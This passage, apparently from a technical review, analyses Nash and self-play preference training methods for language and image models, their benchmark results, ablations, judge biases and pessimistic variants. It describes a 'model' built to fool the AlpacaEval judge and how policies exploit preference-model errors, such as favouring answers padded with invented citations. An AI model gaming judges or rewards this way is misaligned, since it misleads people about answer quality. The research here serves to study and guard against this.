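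MNPO also comes first on Arena-Hard and under all three judges, which strengthens the evidence from its AlpacaEval lead. These results aren't independent, since they come from the same trained models, but they make it less likely that MNPO's lead was due to luck with one set of prompts.

### Ties and losses

RSPO tied with SimPO even though PairRM was the judge. RSPO had trained on PairRM's preferences, so the comparison should, if anything, have favoured it. RSPO's results against SPPO are also mixed on ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately. RSPO scores 0.003 higher overall (0.719 compared with 0.716), but 0.003 lower on both honesty and helpfulness.

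The RSPO model gives more varied answers than the SPPO model. *RSPO* measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap, so lower values mean more variety. After three rounds, the overlap is 0.758 for SPPO and 0.714 for RSPO. With the usual KL penalty alone, the overlap falls further, to 0.691, but the AlpacaEval score is about one point lower.

SPPO lowered Gemma-2-9B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 45.0% to 43.9%, even though it improved the model by almost six points on AlpacaEval. SimPO left the Arena-Hard score essentially unchanged.

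Preference training can also damage knowledge and reasoning, so Wu and colleagues ran 11 tests with objective answers. These are the changes from the starting model on five of them, in percentage points:

| method | GPQA (science) | MMLU (general knowledge) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Minerva-Math | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
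| SimPO | +4.0 | +1.4 | −7.3 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| SPPO | −2.0 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| INPO | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| MNPO | +5.1 | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.7 | +1.2 |

The only large drop is SimPO's on TruthfulQA. Every method except MNPO made the model slightly worse at writing code, but the coding test, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, and MNPO's gain is two more correct solutions.

MNPO has the highest average among these methods on the knowledge and reasoning tests, which the paper attributes partly to strong graduate-level reasoning. The lead comes entirely from GPQA, the graduate-level reasoning test. The GPQA scores correspond to a set of 198 questions, so MNPO answered ten more correctly than the starting model. Without GPQA, MNPO's average on the other six tests, which cover instruction following, knowledge and common sense, is 77.4%, below SPPO's 77.8% and DPO's 77.6%.

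The maths result is even more fragile. MNPO scored 3.3% on AIME 2024, which is one correct answer out of 30, while every older method scored zero. Without AIME, SPPO's average on the other maths and coding tests is slightly higher than MNPO's. Together, the tests are decent evidence that these methods do little damage to a model's other abilities, but they don't show that MNPO makes a model better at reasoning.

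### A test on images

If self-play helps with preference training in general, it should also work outside text. Hu and colleagues tried self-play on two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. Both are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it to form an image. It is impractical to calculate the probability of a finished image, so the loss compares how accurately the models predict the noise at a randomly chosen step.

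For each prompt, the current model produces eight images, which five automatic scorers rank. The image with the best average rank becomes the winner, and the one with the worst becomes the loser. The update combines the logistic loss from DPO with INPO's two anchors, the previous policy and the reference policy.

The most informative comparison is with online DPO, which is the same update with all the weight on the reference policy. Diff.-NPO's best setting divides the weight equally between the two anchors. The table shows win rates against the original generator, averaged over the five scorers:

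| test prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5, online DPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diff.-NPO | SDXL, online DPO | SDXL, Diff.-NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 74.8% | 78.5% | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| PartiPrompts | 71.1% | 72.6% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| HPSv2 | 75.8% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 77.3% |

Diff.-NPO leads in all six comparisons by 1.5 to 5 points. As with text, most of the improvement over the starting model comes from preference training in general, and the Nash-style changes add a few points.

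The averages hide some losses. On CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, online DPO beat Diff.-NPO on all three sets of prompts for SDXL. On PartiPrompts, even the original generator beat Diff.-NPO on CLIP, winning 54% of comparisons. On the same prompts, the aesthetic scorer rated Diff.-NPO above the original 85% of the time. The training seems to have made images more attractive without making them match their prompts better.

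On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an earlier self-play method called SPIN has a higher aesthetic win rate than Diff.-NPO on every set of prompts. Hu and colleagues used a published SPIN model instead of training one on their own data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the methods than the one with online DPO.

The same five scorers chose the training pairs and judged the results, and no human compared the images. A high win rate therefore shows that the model learned what the scorers reward, which may differ from what people like. Ranking images by their average position is a Borda rule, which turns any cycle among the scorers into a single order. The experiment therefore can't show an advantage on cyclic preferences, but it does test whether mixing the two anchors helps an image generator learn from ranked pairs.

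When Hu and colleagues replaced the logistic loss with INPO's squared loss, win rates fell substantially. They point out that INPO's proof assumes noisy verdicts, in which the less popular response sometimes wins, while their scorers always choose the higher-ranked image. Taking the best and worst of eight images to form a pair also breaks the proof's assumption that the two responses are independent. Language model experiments often build their pairs in similar ways, so the theory behind the squared loss may fit less well there too.

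### Results from 2024 and earlier

The largest benchmark gain in the first table comes from 2024, when Rosset and colleagues reported that DNO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate from 7% to 33%. By the Bradley-Terry conversion, that corresponds to beating the starting model 87% of the time. But GPT-4 Turbo was the teacher and judge in training and also the opponent and judge on AlpacaEval, so the 26-point gain includes whatever the model learned by imitating its later judge. DNO also started from a lower win rate than MNPO did with Gemma-2-9B, which left it more room to improve.

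In the same year, SPPO raised Mistral-7B from 17.1% to 28.5% without a stronger teacher, using feedback from the much smaller PairRM. The SPPO paper's own iterative DPO runs peaked at 24.2% in the second round and then fell to 22.3%, four to six points below SPPO. Against Snorkel's iterative DPO model, SPPO's lead is only 2.1 points after length correction. The raw win rates are 31.0% and 30.2%, and the correction widens the gap because Snorkel's answers are about a quarter longer.

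In experiments by Wu and colleagues, INPO and SPPO are level on AlpacaEval, but INPO leads by four points on Arena-Hard.

The first Nash-style experiments did not measure win rates on AlpacaEval. The SPO experiments involved no language model, and those for Nash-MD and online IPO compared trained models with one another on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise.

The Nash-MD experiment is unusually relevant because it varied only the opponent. On its task, an opponent that mixed the current and reference policies gave better results than either the fixed opponent of the average-case objective or the pure self-play opponent of the worst-case game.

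## What produces the gains?

Practical DNO combines an approximate form of self-play with fresh samples from the current model, answers from a stronger teacher, and a judge that also scores the final evaluation. Most other methods also combine several changes, so a higher win rate is weak evidence that the game objective produces the gain unless experimenters also vary the components one at a time.

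### Inside the original DNO runs

Rosset and colleagues made some of these comparisons themselves. Every run in the table started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used the 60,000 or so prompts in UltraFeedback. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval:

| training | length-controlled win rate | raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.8% | 7.0% |
| fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 11.6% | 8.0% |
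| pairs in which the teacher always wins | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| all of DNO's pairs, in one pass | 18.6% | 18.3% |
| offline DPO | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| only pairs that the teacher really won | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| full DNO | 22.6% | 25.0% |

The better-known 33% came from a run with ten times as many prompts and six rounds instead of three. The usual summary of that run, a rise from 7% to 33%, compares a raw win rate with a length-controlled one. The length-controlled rate rose from 10.8% to 33.1%.

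Offline DPO, which uses no fresh samples or self-play, achieves about three quarters of DNO's length-controlled gain. Part of the gain didn't require preference data. The starting model had been trained for only one pass over its fine-tuning data, and two more passes raised its score to 15.9%.

Fine-tuning the model to copy GPT-4 Turbo's answers added less than a point. Those answers were far more useful when paired with the model's own. When Rosset and colleagues kept only the pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had rated its own answer above the model's, the result came within a point of full DNO after length correction, though its raw win rate was almost six points lower. That run never compared two of the model's own answers, so those comparisons can't have produced most of the gain.

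The one-pass run tests the value of fresh data by training the starting model once on the shuffled pairs from all three rounds. Although it used the same pairs as DNO, it scored four points lower. Training a model on its current answers therefore seems to help. But DNO also resets its anchor to the current model in every round, which the one-pass run couldn't do, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. On MT-Bench, however, the one-pass model scored higher than DNO, at 7.70 compared with 7.48.

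### An independent replication

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt practical DNO from its published description and tried it on two other models. They ran the experiments in 2024 and know of no earlier independent replication. Each run had three rounds and took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers and rated all the candidates. It was also the judge on AlpacaEval, where each model faced two opponents, GPT-4o itself and an older version of GPT-4. These are the length-controlled win rates:

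| | Llama 3.1 8B, against GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, against older GPT-4 | Mistral 7B, against GPT-4o | Mistral 7B, against older GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 31.7% | 49.6% | 6.8% | 18.4% |
| offline DPO | 37.0% | 66.4% | 7.1% | 23.3% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 9.9% | 33.6% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% | 13.6% | 38.7% |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 18.4% | 38.2% |
| larger model from the same family | 41.4% | 55.2% | 23.1% | 41.8% |

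The replication confirms that DNO's gains extend beyond one starting model. It is less clear how much DNO adds to offline DPO. For Llama, offline DPO achieved 39% of DNO's gain against GPT-4o but 82% against the older GPT-4. Offline DPO barely improved Mistral's results against GPT-4o, while DNO added nearly 12 points.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model finished ahead of the 70-billion-parameter one, although the two never played each other. Tsai and colleagues point out that SimPO, which uses no self-play, had already lifted the previous 8B Llama model above its 70B counterpart on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, by 44.7% to 34.4%. A smaller model can therefore overtake a larger one from the same family on this benchmark without self-play.

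The team also ran SPPO and online DPO, and both resulting models performed worse than the starting model. They tuned only the learning rate for these methods, so they draw no conclusions from the results.

### Taking DNO apart

To find out which parts matter, Tsai and colleagues removed or changed one at a time. They used Llama with GPT-4o as the opponent, in a separate setup whose full version scored slightly lower than the main run:

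| version | length-controlled win rate | raw win rate | average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| full DNO | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| no teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| teacher always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| only pairs that the teacher really won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| no pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Without the teacher's answers, training still raised the model's score by five points, so the model learned something from GPT-4o's ratings of the model's own answers. But including the teacher's answers added another seven points on the length-controlled measure.

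Removing look-back (the pairs from earlier rounds) had the largest effect. This run started from a different checkpoint from the others. Compared with a run from the same checkpoint that kept the old pairs, it scored 9.9 points lower with length correction and 3.5 lower without it. The old pairs make the data less fresh, so fresh samples can't be the whole explanation. The model may return to earlier bad behaviour once its training data no longer includes examples of it, but the experiments measured only overall scores, so they couldn't test this.

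The raw win rates suggest that these parts all matter much less. Full DNO's raw win rate is less than a point above that of the version without teacher answers, and slightly below that of the version in which the teacher always wins. Most of full DNO's lead comes from the length correction, which raises its score by two points and lowers the others by between one and seven. This is surprising because full DNO gives the longest answers, and the correction normally penalises long answers.

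The number of answers sampled from the model per prompt had little effect on the length-controlled win rate, which was 44.9% with one answer, 46.0% with three, 43.9% with five and 44.2% with seven. With one answer per prompt, every training pair compares the model's answer with the teacher's, so the gain in that run didn't come from comparing two of the model's own answers. That run still scored a point higher than the five-answer run, with a tenth as many pairs.

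Raising the minimum rating gap between winner and loser from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 149,000 to 1,800, but the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%.

Each configuration had only one run, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. The default settings scored 45.3% in the main run, 43.9% in the setup for the table above, and 37.7% in the code for the rating-difference test. These setups differed in their implementation, but the spread is worrying because it is about as large as most of the effects in the table. The learning rate mattered as much, since the two values tried differed by 5 to 10 points in win rate against the older GPT-4.

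### The same objective, trained well or badly

Zhang and Ranganath tested more directly whether the choice of objective matters. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) and OpenAssistant (OASST), and then trained it with reinforcement learning to beat that fine-tuned version of itself. They varied three things:

- the objective, which maximised the plain win rate, its log-odds or its logarithm;
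- the strength of the KL penalty, with four values from 0.001 to 1;
- the source of preferences, which was the judge that would later evaluate the model, a separately trained preference model, or a Bradley-Terry reward model.

With two datasets, that makes 72 combinations. Averaging their published win rates over the other choices gives:

| | HH | OASST |
|---|---|---|
| plain win rate | 62.2% | 57.1% |
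| log-odds | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| logarithm | 46.2% | 59.7% |
| evaluation judge | 51.7% | 55.6% |
| learned preference model | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 55.9% | 59.3% |

The logarithm is the worst objective on HH and the best on OASST. The evaluation judge had the lowest average of any preference source on both datasets, even though it should have been the best because it let the models train on exactly the standard used to judge them. A penalty of 0.1 did better on average in both cases than the weakest penalty, which theory predicts should allow the highest win rate.

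None of these choices reliably predicted the win rate, but the training loss did (p = 0.00008 in a rank correlation test). Zhang and Ranganath concluded that how well the optimisation succeeds matters more than the exact objective. Some of this correlation is built in. For the plain win rate, the training loss is essentially the win rate on the training samples with the penalty subtracted, so a run with a good loss should also do well on the test. The range of results is more striking, with win rates from 34% to 70%. In 19 of the 72 combinations, the trained model lost to the model it had trained to beat.

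The comparison with simpler methods supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on preferred answers and DPO with a strong penalty both improved the model about as much as theory predicted. RLHF fell well short of the predicted improvement, and did even worse when it used the evaluation judge's exact preferences instead of a learned reward model.

All these runs had a fixed opponent. Zhang and Ranganath discuss two-player games in their theory but didn't use one in training, so their experiments can't show whether the worst-case objective has an advantage. The experiments do make it harder to attribute a difference of a few points between two methods to the game, because one method may have been easier to optimise.

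### How much comes from the judge?

Judges tend to favour long answers. GPT-4 Turbo is the standard opponent on AlpacaEval, so it scores 50% against itself. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

The length correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. This narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates to 41.9%–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

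Even so, the same two instructions moved the corrected score of the older GPT-4 from 21.6% to 33.8%, almost as large a gain as DNO gave Llama against GPT-4o. Some of the difference may reflect answer quality, because a very concise answer can leave out something useful, but changing the style can clearly produce a gain of this size without training.

The correction also needs a model to give both short and long answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this mix and may give bad estimates without it. This requirement matters for the DNO replication, where Mistral's average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

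In Llama's offline DPO run, the correction reversed the result. Against the older GPT-4, offline DPO lowered the uncorrected win rate from 62.2% to 54.1% but raised the corrected win rate from 49.6% to 66.4%. The DPO model's answers were about as long on average as the starting model's.

A judge can also favour models trained on its own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then used all three large models to judge the copies against one another.

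The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate is above the average of the two judges' results when its own teacher is the judge, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 62% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 38% according to the other judge, the average is 50% and the score is 24%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the average score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends heavily on which models are involved.

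Leakage fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, and to 2.8% when it came from another series in the same family. It was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the large models only chose between answers for DPO training instead of writing them. Methods such as SPPO, which use a preference model only to judge answers, should therefore have less leakage than DNO. In the replication, GPT-4o's answers won in 23% to 67% of the new training pairs, depending on the model and the round.

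Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the rater to see whether DNO needs a proprietary model. With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater, the 8B model reached a 40.1% win rate against GPT-4o and kept 62% of its original gain. With Mistral Large as the rater, the Mistral model reached 16.3% and kept 82%. Against the older GPT-4, the 8B model kept only 45% of its gain, while the Mistral model matched its original gain.

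GPT-4o's ratings may have been more accurate, or GPT-4o as a judge may have preferred the model trained on its own ratings. The near-zero leakage score between GPT-4o and Llama favours the first explanation, although two judges with the same bias would also produce a score near zero. GPT-4o was still the judge in all these runs. No record was kept of which model wrote the teacher's answers, and there were no human ratings to check the results against.

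In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "model" that returned the same irrelevant text for every prompt. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 86.5% after length correction, when the best verified model scored 57.5%. They had designed the text to deceive the judge, so this isn't evidence that DNO or SPPO models do anything similar, but it shows that a high win rate doesn't prove a model's answers are good.

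### How to test a worst-case claim

Even with a perfect judge, a win rate against GPT-4o or the starting model measures only average-case performance, so it can't confirm a worst-case guarantee.

Cai and colleagues suggest that theory can fill this gap. They argue that if an algorithm has last-iterate convergence, its final policy can count as a strategically aligned solution, because alignment is then the limit of the learning process and not just an observation. That would be reasonable if training met the theorems' conditions, but the published runs use step sizes far outside the proven range and stop after a few rounds, so their final policies still need testing.

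One test is cross-play, in which every trained model plays every other. Liu et al. and Zhou et al. both published cross-play results, and Tiapkin et al. compared Nash Prox directly with two other methods. In the replication of DNO, each model played only the same two outside opponents, so there are no cross-play results.

Cross-play can refute a worst-case claim because a model's lowest win rate sets a lower limit on its duality gap. For Liu and colleagues' Llama models, the gap without a KL penalty is at least 0.57 for DPO, 0.28 for INPO and 0.20 for iterative IPO, ignoring sampling error. COMAL beat every rival, so these results don't show how large its gap might be.

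A table of well-trained models can easily miss the strongest opponent. In the 70% cycle, a policy that always gives A loses most heavily to one that always gives C. But C does badly against the reference policy, so no method that trains against the reference policy would produce this opponent. It helps to add old checkpoints and models with different objectives to the table, but the more direct approach is to train an opponent for the purpose:

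1. Freeze the finished model.
2. Train a new model to beat it, using the average-case objective with the frozen model as the opponent.
3. Repeat this from several starting points and random seeds.
4. Choose the strongest opponent and measure its win rate on new prompts.

If the opponent wins 58% of the time, the gap is at least 0.16. If no opponent wins more than 50% of the time, that is strong evidence for the claim, but the opponents' training may also have failed. This is a real concern because more than a quarter of the combinations Zhang and Ranganath tried lost to their fixed opponent. The cross-play results from Liu and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues compare the outputs of rival methods, not opponents trained to beat a particular finished model.

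Self-play already provides a weak version of this test, because each round trains a policy to beat the previous one. Developers could run one extra round after choosing their final model and report the result.

An evaluator can also estimate the gap without training an opponent. For any one prompt, the worst opponent always gives the same response, so the evaluator can collect many candidate responses and look for the one that most often beats the model. Liu and colleagues could calculate the gap exactly in their game with three responses. Hosseini and colleagues prove limits on the gap for their methods, but their language model results are win rates against fixed answers.

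Choosing the best of many candidates biases the estimated gap upward. Suppose a model is unbeatable and 64 candidate responses each have a 50% chance of beating it. If the evaluator compares each candidate with 16 of the model's answers, the luckiest one will appear to win about 80% of the time, giving an estimated gap of 0.6 when the true gap is zero. The evaluator therefore has to measure the chosen response again with new comparisons, and the result is still only a lower limit on the gap.

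Both searches optimise against a judge, so they may find an opponent like the constant answer that scored 86.5%. Such an opponent would disprove the guarantee under that judge's preferences, but the evaluator would have to ask people or an unrelated judge whether its answers are also better.

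## What if the preference model is wrong?

The worst-case game protects a policy against every opponent, but the preference model determines which response wins each comparison. If the model is wrong about some responses, a policy can be unbeatable under the model and still lose when people judge it. Average-case training has the same weakness because it also maximises a win rate that the preference model estimates.

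### How training exploits an error

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 99% of the time and an answer padded with invented citations 1% of the time. Annotators have hardly ever seen the padded answer. They would prefer it to the ordinary one only 10% of the time, but the preference model estimates 90%. The regularised Nash policy therefore multiplies the padded answer's odds by exp(0.4/τ):

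| τ | probability of the padded answer | estimated win rate against the reference policy | true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 89.6% | 10.4% |

When a policy exploits errors in the preference model, it gets worse as it appears to improve. A strong KL penalty prevents this, but it would also suppress a rare answer that people actually prefer 90% of the time. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) point out that the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but doesn't account for how uncertain the preference model is about the new responses.

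A single misleading comparison can cause the same problem. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that one sample of a poor response can lead DPO, IPO and similar methods to a very bad policy, even when the data cover the good responses well. Staying close to the initial model isn't enough to prevent this.

Disagreement between several preference models gives some warning of errors. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, using a language model's verdicts as the true preferences. On new prompts, the average of the five predictions favoured the wrong response in 24.3% of comparisons. The error rate was 40.6% in the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most, and 8% in the tenth where they agreed most. Agreement therefore makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out, since all five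 models can make the same mistake.

### Pessimism about the preference model

Gupta and colleagues start with the set of all preference functions that fit the training comparisons almost as well as the best one. They look for the policy with the highest worst-case payoff across opponents and the functions in this set. In the example above, the data contain so little about the padded answer that a 10% win rate may fit them as well as 90%, so a pessimistic policy can't be chosen on the assumption that the higher figure is right.

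Taken literally, this objective can favour the responses a policy should avoid. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, and nobody has ever compared C with either. A policy gives A with probability a and C with probability c. If the opponent always gives C, the worst plausible preference function makes C always beat A and B, so the policy wins only c/2 of its comparisons. If the opponent always gives A, the worst function makes A always beat C, and the policy wins a/2. The best compromise is to give A and C half the time each, which guarantees a win rate of 25%.

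The policy therefore gives an untested answer half the time. This wouldn't happen with a pessimistic reward model, which would give C a low score. In the game, the opponent can also choose C, and the policy has to prepare for the possibility that C is excellent. If people in fact always prefer A to C, a policy that always gives A beats the compromise 75% of the time. (The paper's formula gives 100%, but half of these comparisons are between A and itself.)

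The remedy is to allow only opponents whose responses the data cover well. In this example, the opponent can then give only A or B, and the pessimistic policy always gives A. Gupta and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true win rate against any covered opponent is at least

1/2 − 2√(C · ε).

Here C measures how far the opponent may differ from the policy that produced the data, and ε is the largest average difference between two plausible preference functions over pairs of responses from that policy. The guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny. C = 4 covers every opponent that is at most twice as likely as the data policy to give any particular response. Against these opponents, the guaranteed win rate is only 10% if ε is 0.01, and 37% if ε is 0.001.

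### Is the KL penalty enough?

In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a KL penalty makes explicit pessimism unnecessary. They prove that with n samples, the duality gap of the regularised game shrinks in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/√n in earlier work. Their explanation is that a response the reference policy almost never gives will stay rare, whatever its estimated payoff.

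That is true only if the penalty is strong enough. In the example with invented citations, the padded answer rises from 1% to 36% at τ = 0.1. The proof also requires data that cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every alternative. If one response is missing from the data, no policy meets this condition. Gupta and colleagues say there is no hope of meeting it with language models, because their preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses.

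Evidence from reward models also suggests that the KL penalty can exclude good policies along with bad ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies with and without it. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty led the policy to exploit the model's errors. With a pessimistic reward model, training without the penalty produced good policies far from the reference policy, which the penalty would have excluded.

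### P3O: a preference model that pushes back

Gupta and colleagues' practical algorithm, P3O (pessimistic preference-based policy optimisation), trains the policy and the preference model against each other. In each step:

1. The policy becomes more likely to beat a moving average of its past versions, according to the current preference model. It also pays the usual KL penalty.
2. The preference model changes its predictions so that the policy wins less often. It pays a penalty for departing from its original predictions on pairs like those in the data.
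3. The moving average absorbs a little of the new policy.

The penalty keeps the preference model close to the annotators' judgements on familiar pairs. The preference model can still lower the policy's win rate on unfamiliar pairs with little penalty, so the policy gains less from exploiting errors there.

The algorithm is only loosely connected to the guarantee. It maximises an upper bound on the pessimistic objective, and raising that bound doesn't ensure that the objective itself is high. The standard version also leaves out the restriction on opponents that solved the problem with A, B and C. An optional version approximates it by mixing the opponent with the policy that produced the data.

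Gupta and colleagues tested P3O on summarisation and on training a helpful assistant. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared each trained policy with the reference policy. They tuned every method for its best evaluation result. DPO and REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, needed a strong KL penalty to avoid exploiting the reward, and both had lower win rates than P3O. P3O's quality also did not decline as training continued.

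Nash-EMA is the most informative comparison because, like P3O, it uses a preference model and a moving-average opponent, but it has no pessimism. On summarisation, its win rate levelled off below P3O's. On the assistant task, the two win rates were similar, but Nash-EMA's answers were much longer and more idiosyncratic. PRPO, a simpler version of P3O that uses a reward model, also resisted over-optimisation, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on representing cyclic preferences.

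### Robust Nash Alignment: an adversary with a budget

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, let an adversary change the estimated preference probabilities directly. For each prompt, the adversary has a budget ρ, called the radius. Changing an estimate from p* to p costs

p · log(p / p*) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − p*)),

and the costs for all pairs of responses must add up to no more than ρ. If the adversary spends everything on one pair that the model considers even, a budget of 0.02 lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, and a budget of 0.1 lowers it to 28%.

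The policy maximises its payoff against the worst combination of opponent and altered preferences. This is hard to compute because the opponent's best choice depends on which preferences the adversary alters, and the adversary's best choice depends on the opponent. The paper therefore replaces the fixed budget with a price γ for each unit spent, which gives the payoff

P_τ(π beats π') + γ · (cost of the changes − ρ).

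There are now four players. The policy and the price-setter try to raise this payoff, while the opponent and the adversary try to lower it. In the exact problem, the price can depend on the opponent's choice, but in the approximation the price-setter must choose before the opponent does. Choosing first can't raise the payoff, so the approximation never overstates the policy's worst-case payoff.

However, it can understate the payoff by a lot. The general bound on this error is ρ times the lowest allowed multiplier, and the convergence proof requires that multiplier to be at least 1/(4τ). At τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is therefore at least 0.5, which is as large as the value of the ordinary game. Keeping the bound to 0.05 would require a radius ρ of 0.01, which allows very little uncertainty. A further assumption about the best multiplier removes the error. The guarantee also applies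 to the average of the policies during training, so it again requires storing many models.

### Small games with a fragile majority

Ahmed and colleagues first built 60 games in which three responses form a cycle. One response beats the next only 51.5% to 54% of the time, while the other two majorities are between 75% and 90%. An adversary can reverse the slim majority with a budget of about 0.003. The researchers say that reversing either large majority takes a budget of at least 0.5, but by their own formula a 75% majority takes only 0.14. At the larger radii, the adversary can therefore reverse some of the supposedly secure preferences.

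The comparison policy came from the same game without the adversary. When the radius was the same in training and testing, the robust policy had the better worst-case payoff in all 60 games:

| radius | average improvement in worst-case payoff | share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.049 | 97% |

Training with too large a radius hurt performance. The policy trained for a radius of 0.4 was worse than the ordinary policy in every game when the actual radius was 0.05, and better in only a quarter of the games when it was 0.1.

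### Film reviews and summaries

For the IMDb task, FLAN-T5-large wrote eight continuations for each of 8,000 film-review prompts. Three simulated groups of annotators preferred detailed, concise and balanced text, respectively. Training weighted the groups equally, and testing changed the weights. At a test radius of 0.05, one group's share can grow from a third to about 49%, and at a radius of 0.5 it can reach 82%.

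The reported "win rate" is the share of these mixtures under which the robust policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the ordinary one. It was at least 76.6% in all 25 combinations of training and test radius. The smallest training radius gave the best results, with win rates of 98.6% at a test radius of 0.05 and 84.4% at 0.5.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. A policy that won 50.1% of the time under every mixture would score 100%, and so would an exact copy of the ordinary policy, because ties count as wins. The robust policy must also at least tie on nearly every prompt when the groups have equal weights, since otherwise it would lose under roughly half of the nearby mixtures. But the ordinary policy was trained on equal weights, so robustness to different annotators can't fully explain the results. The robust policy may have moved further from the reference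 policy, or the two may be almost identical on many prompts.

The summarisation test is more realistic. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on TL;DR, with PairRM supplying the preferences. Three language models that had played no part in training then compared its summaries with those from Nash-MD on 1,000 prompts:

| training radius | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Gemma-4 as judge | Nemotron-3 as judge |
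|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The robust policy won in five of the six configurations. Its 49.2% win rate under Nemotron-3 is a statistical tie, since the margin of error with 1,000 prompts is about three points. Increasing the radius raised the win rate by 24 points under Nemotron-3 and lowered it by eight under DeepSeek-R1, so no single radius was best for every judge.

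These are good results on preferences that the policy didn't train on, but they don't isolate the effect of the adversary. The robust method also trains a separate opponent, whereas Nash-MD uses a mixture of the current and reference policies. There is also no check that the new judges' preferences fall within the radius. Cycles probably weren't the main difficulty, because only 1.4% of triples of real model outputs were cyclic under PairRM.

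### Games that penalise bad match-ups

In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) accept the preference model's estimates but object to averaging them. A response that beats each of the opponent's responses 60% of the time has the same average as one that beats two thirds of them 90% of the time and never beats the rest. Their risk-sensitive games replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as the average over the worst third.

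Suppose we add a fourth response, D, to the cycle of A, B and C with 70% win rates, and D wins 48% of the time against each of them. Without a KL penalty, the ordinary Nash policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each and never gives D. Against that policy, A wins 50% of the time on average but only 30% in its worst third, while D wins 48% in both cases. If both players instead maximise their average win rate over the worst third, one equilibrium gives D 89% of the time and divides the rest equally among A, B and C.

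This addresses the complaint that, when preferences form a cycle, the ordinary Nash policy always gives people a response that a large majority would swap for some particular alternative. With D, that majority is only 52%, but an opponent can now beat the policy 51.8% of the time instead of 50%.

Risk-sensitive payoffs may not add up to a constant, so training two models could have been necessary. Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play with one model still works, provided that adding a constant to every outcome changes the risk-adjusted value by the same amount. Estimates of this value from a few samples are usually biased, so they also develop an algorithm that learns a correction alongside the policy.

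Developers can apply the same adjustment to other sources of variation, such as annotator groups or prompts. It changes the equilibrium when applied to annotator groups, but applying it to prompts leaves the equilibrium for each prompt unchanged. Adjusting for prompts can still affect a neural network, because the network shares its parameters across prompts.

The paper reports that the risk adjustment caused no statistically significant drop in preference win rate and consistently improved safety across opponents, metrics and held-out categories of harm. It describes this as robustness without a loss of performance. The example with D shows that some risk-sensitive games do involve such a loss, so this is a finding about the models and datasets tested.

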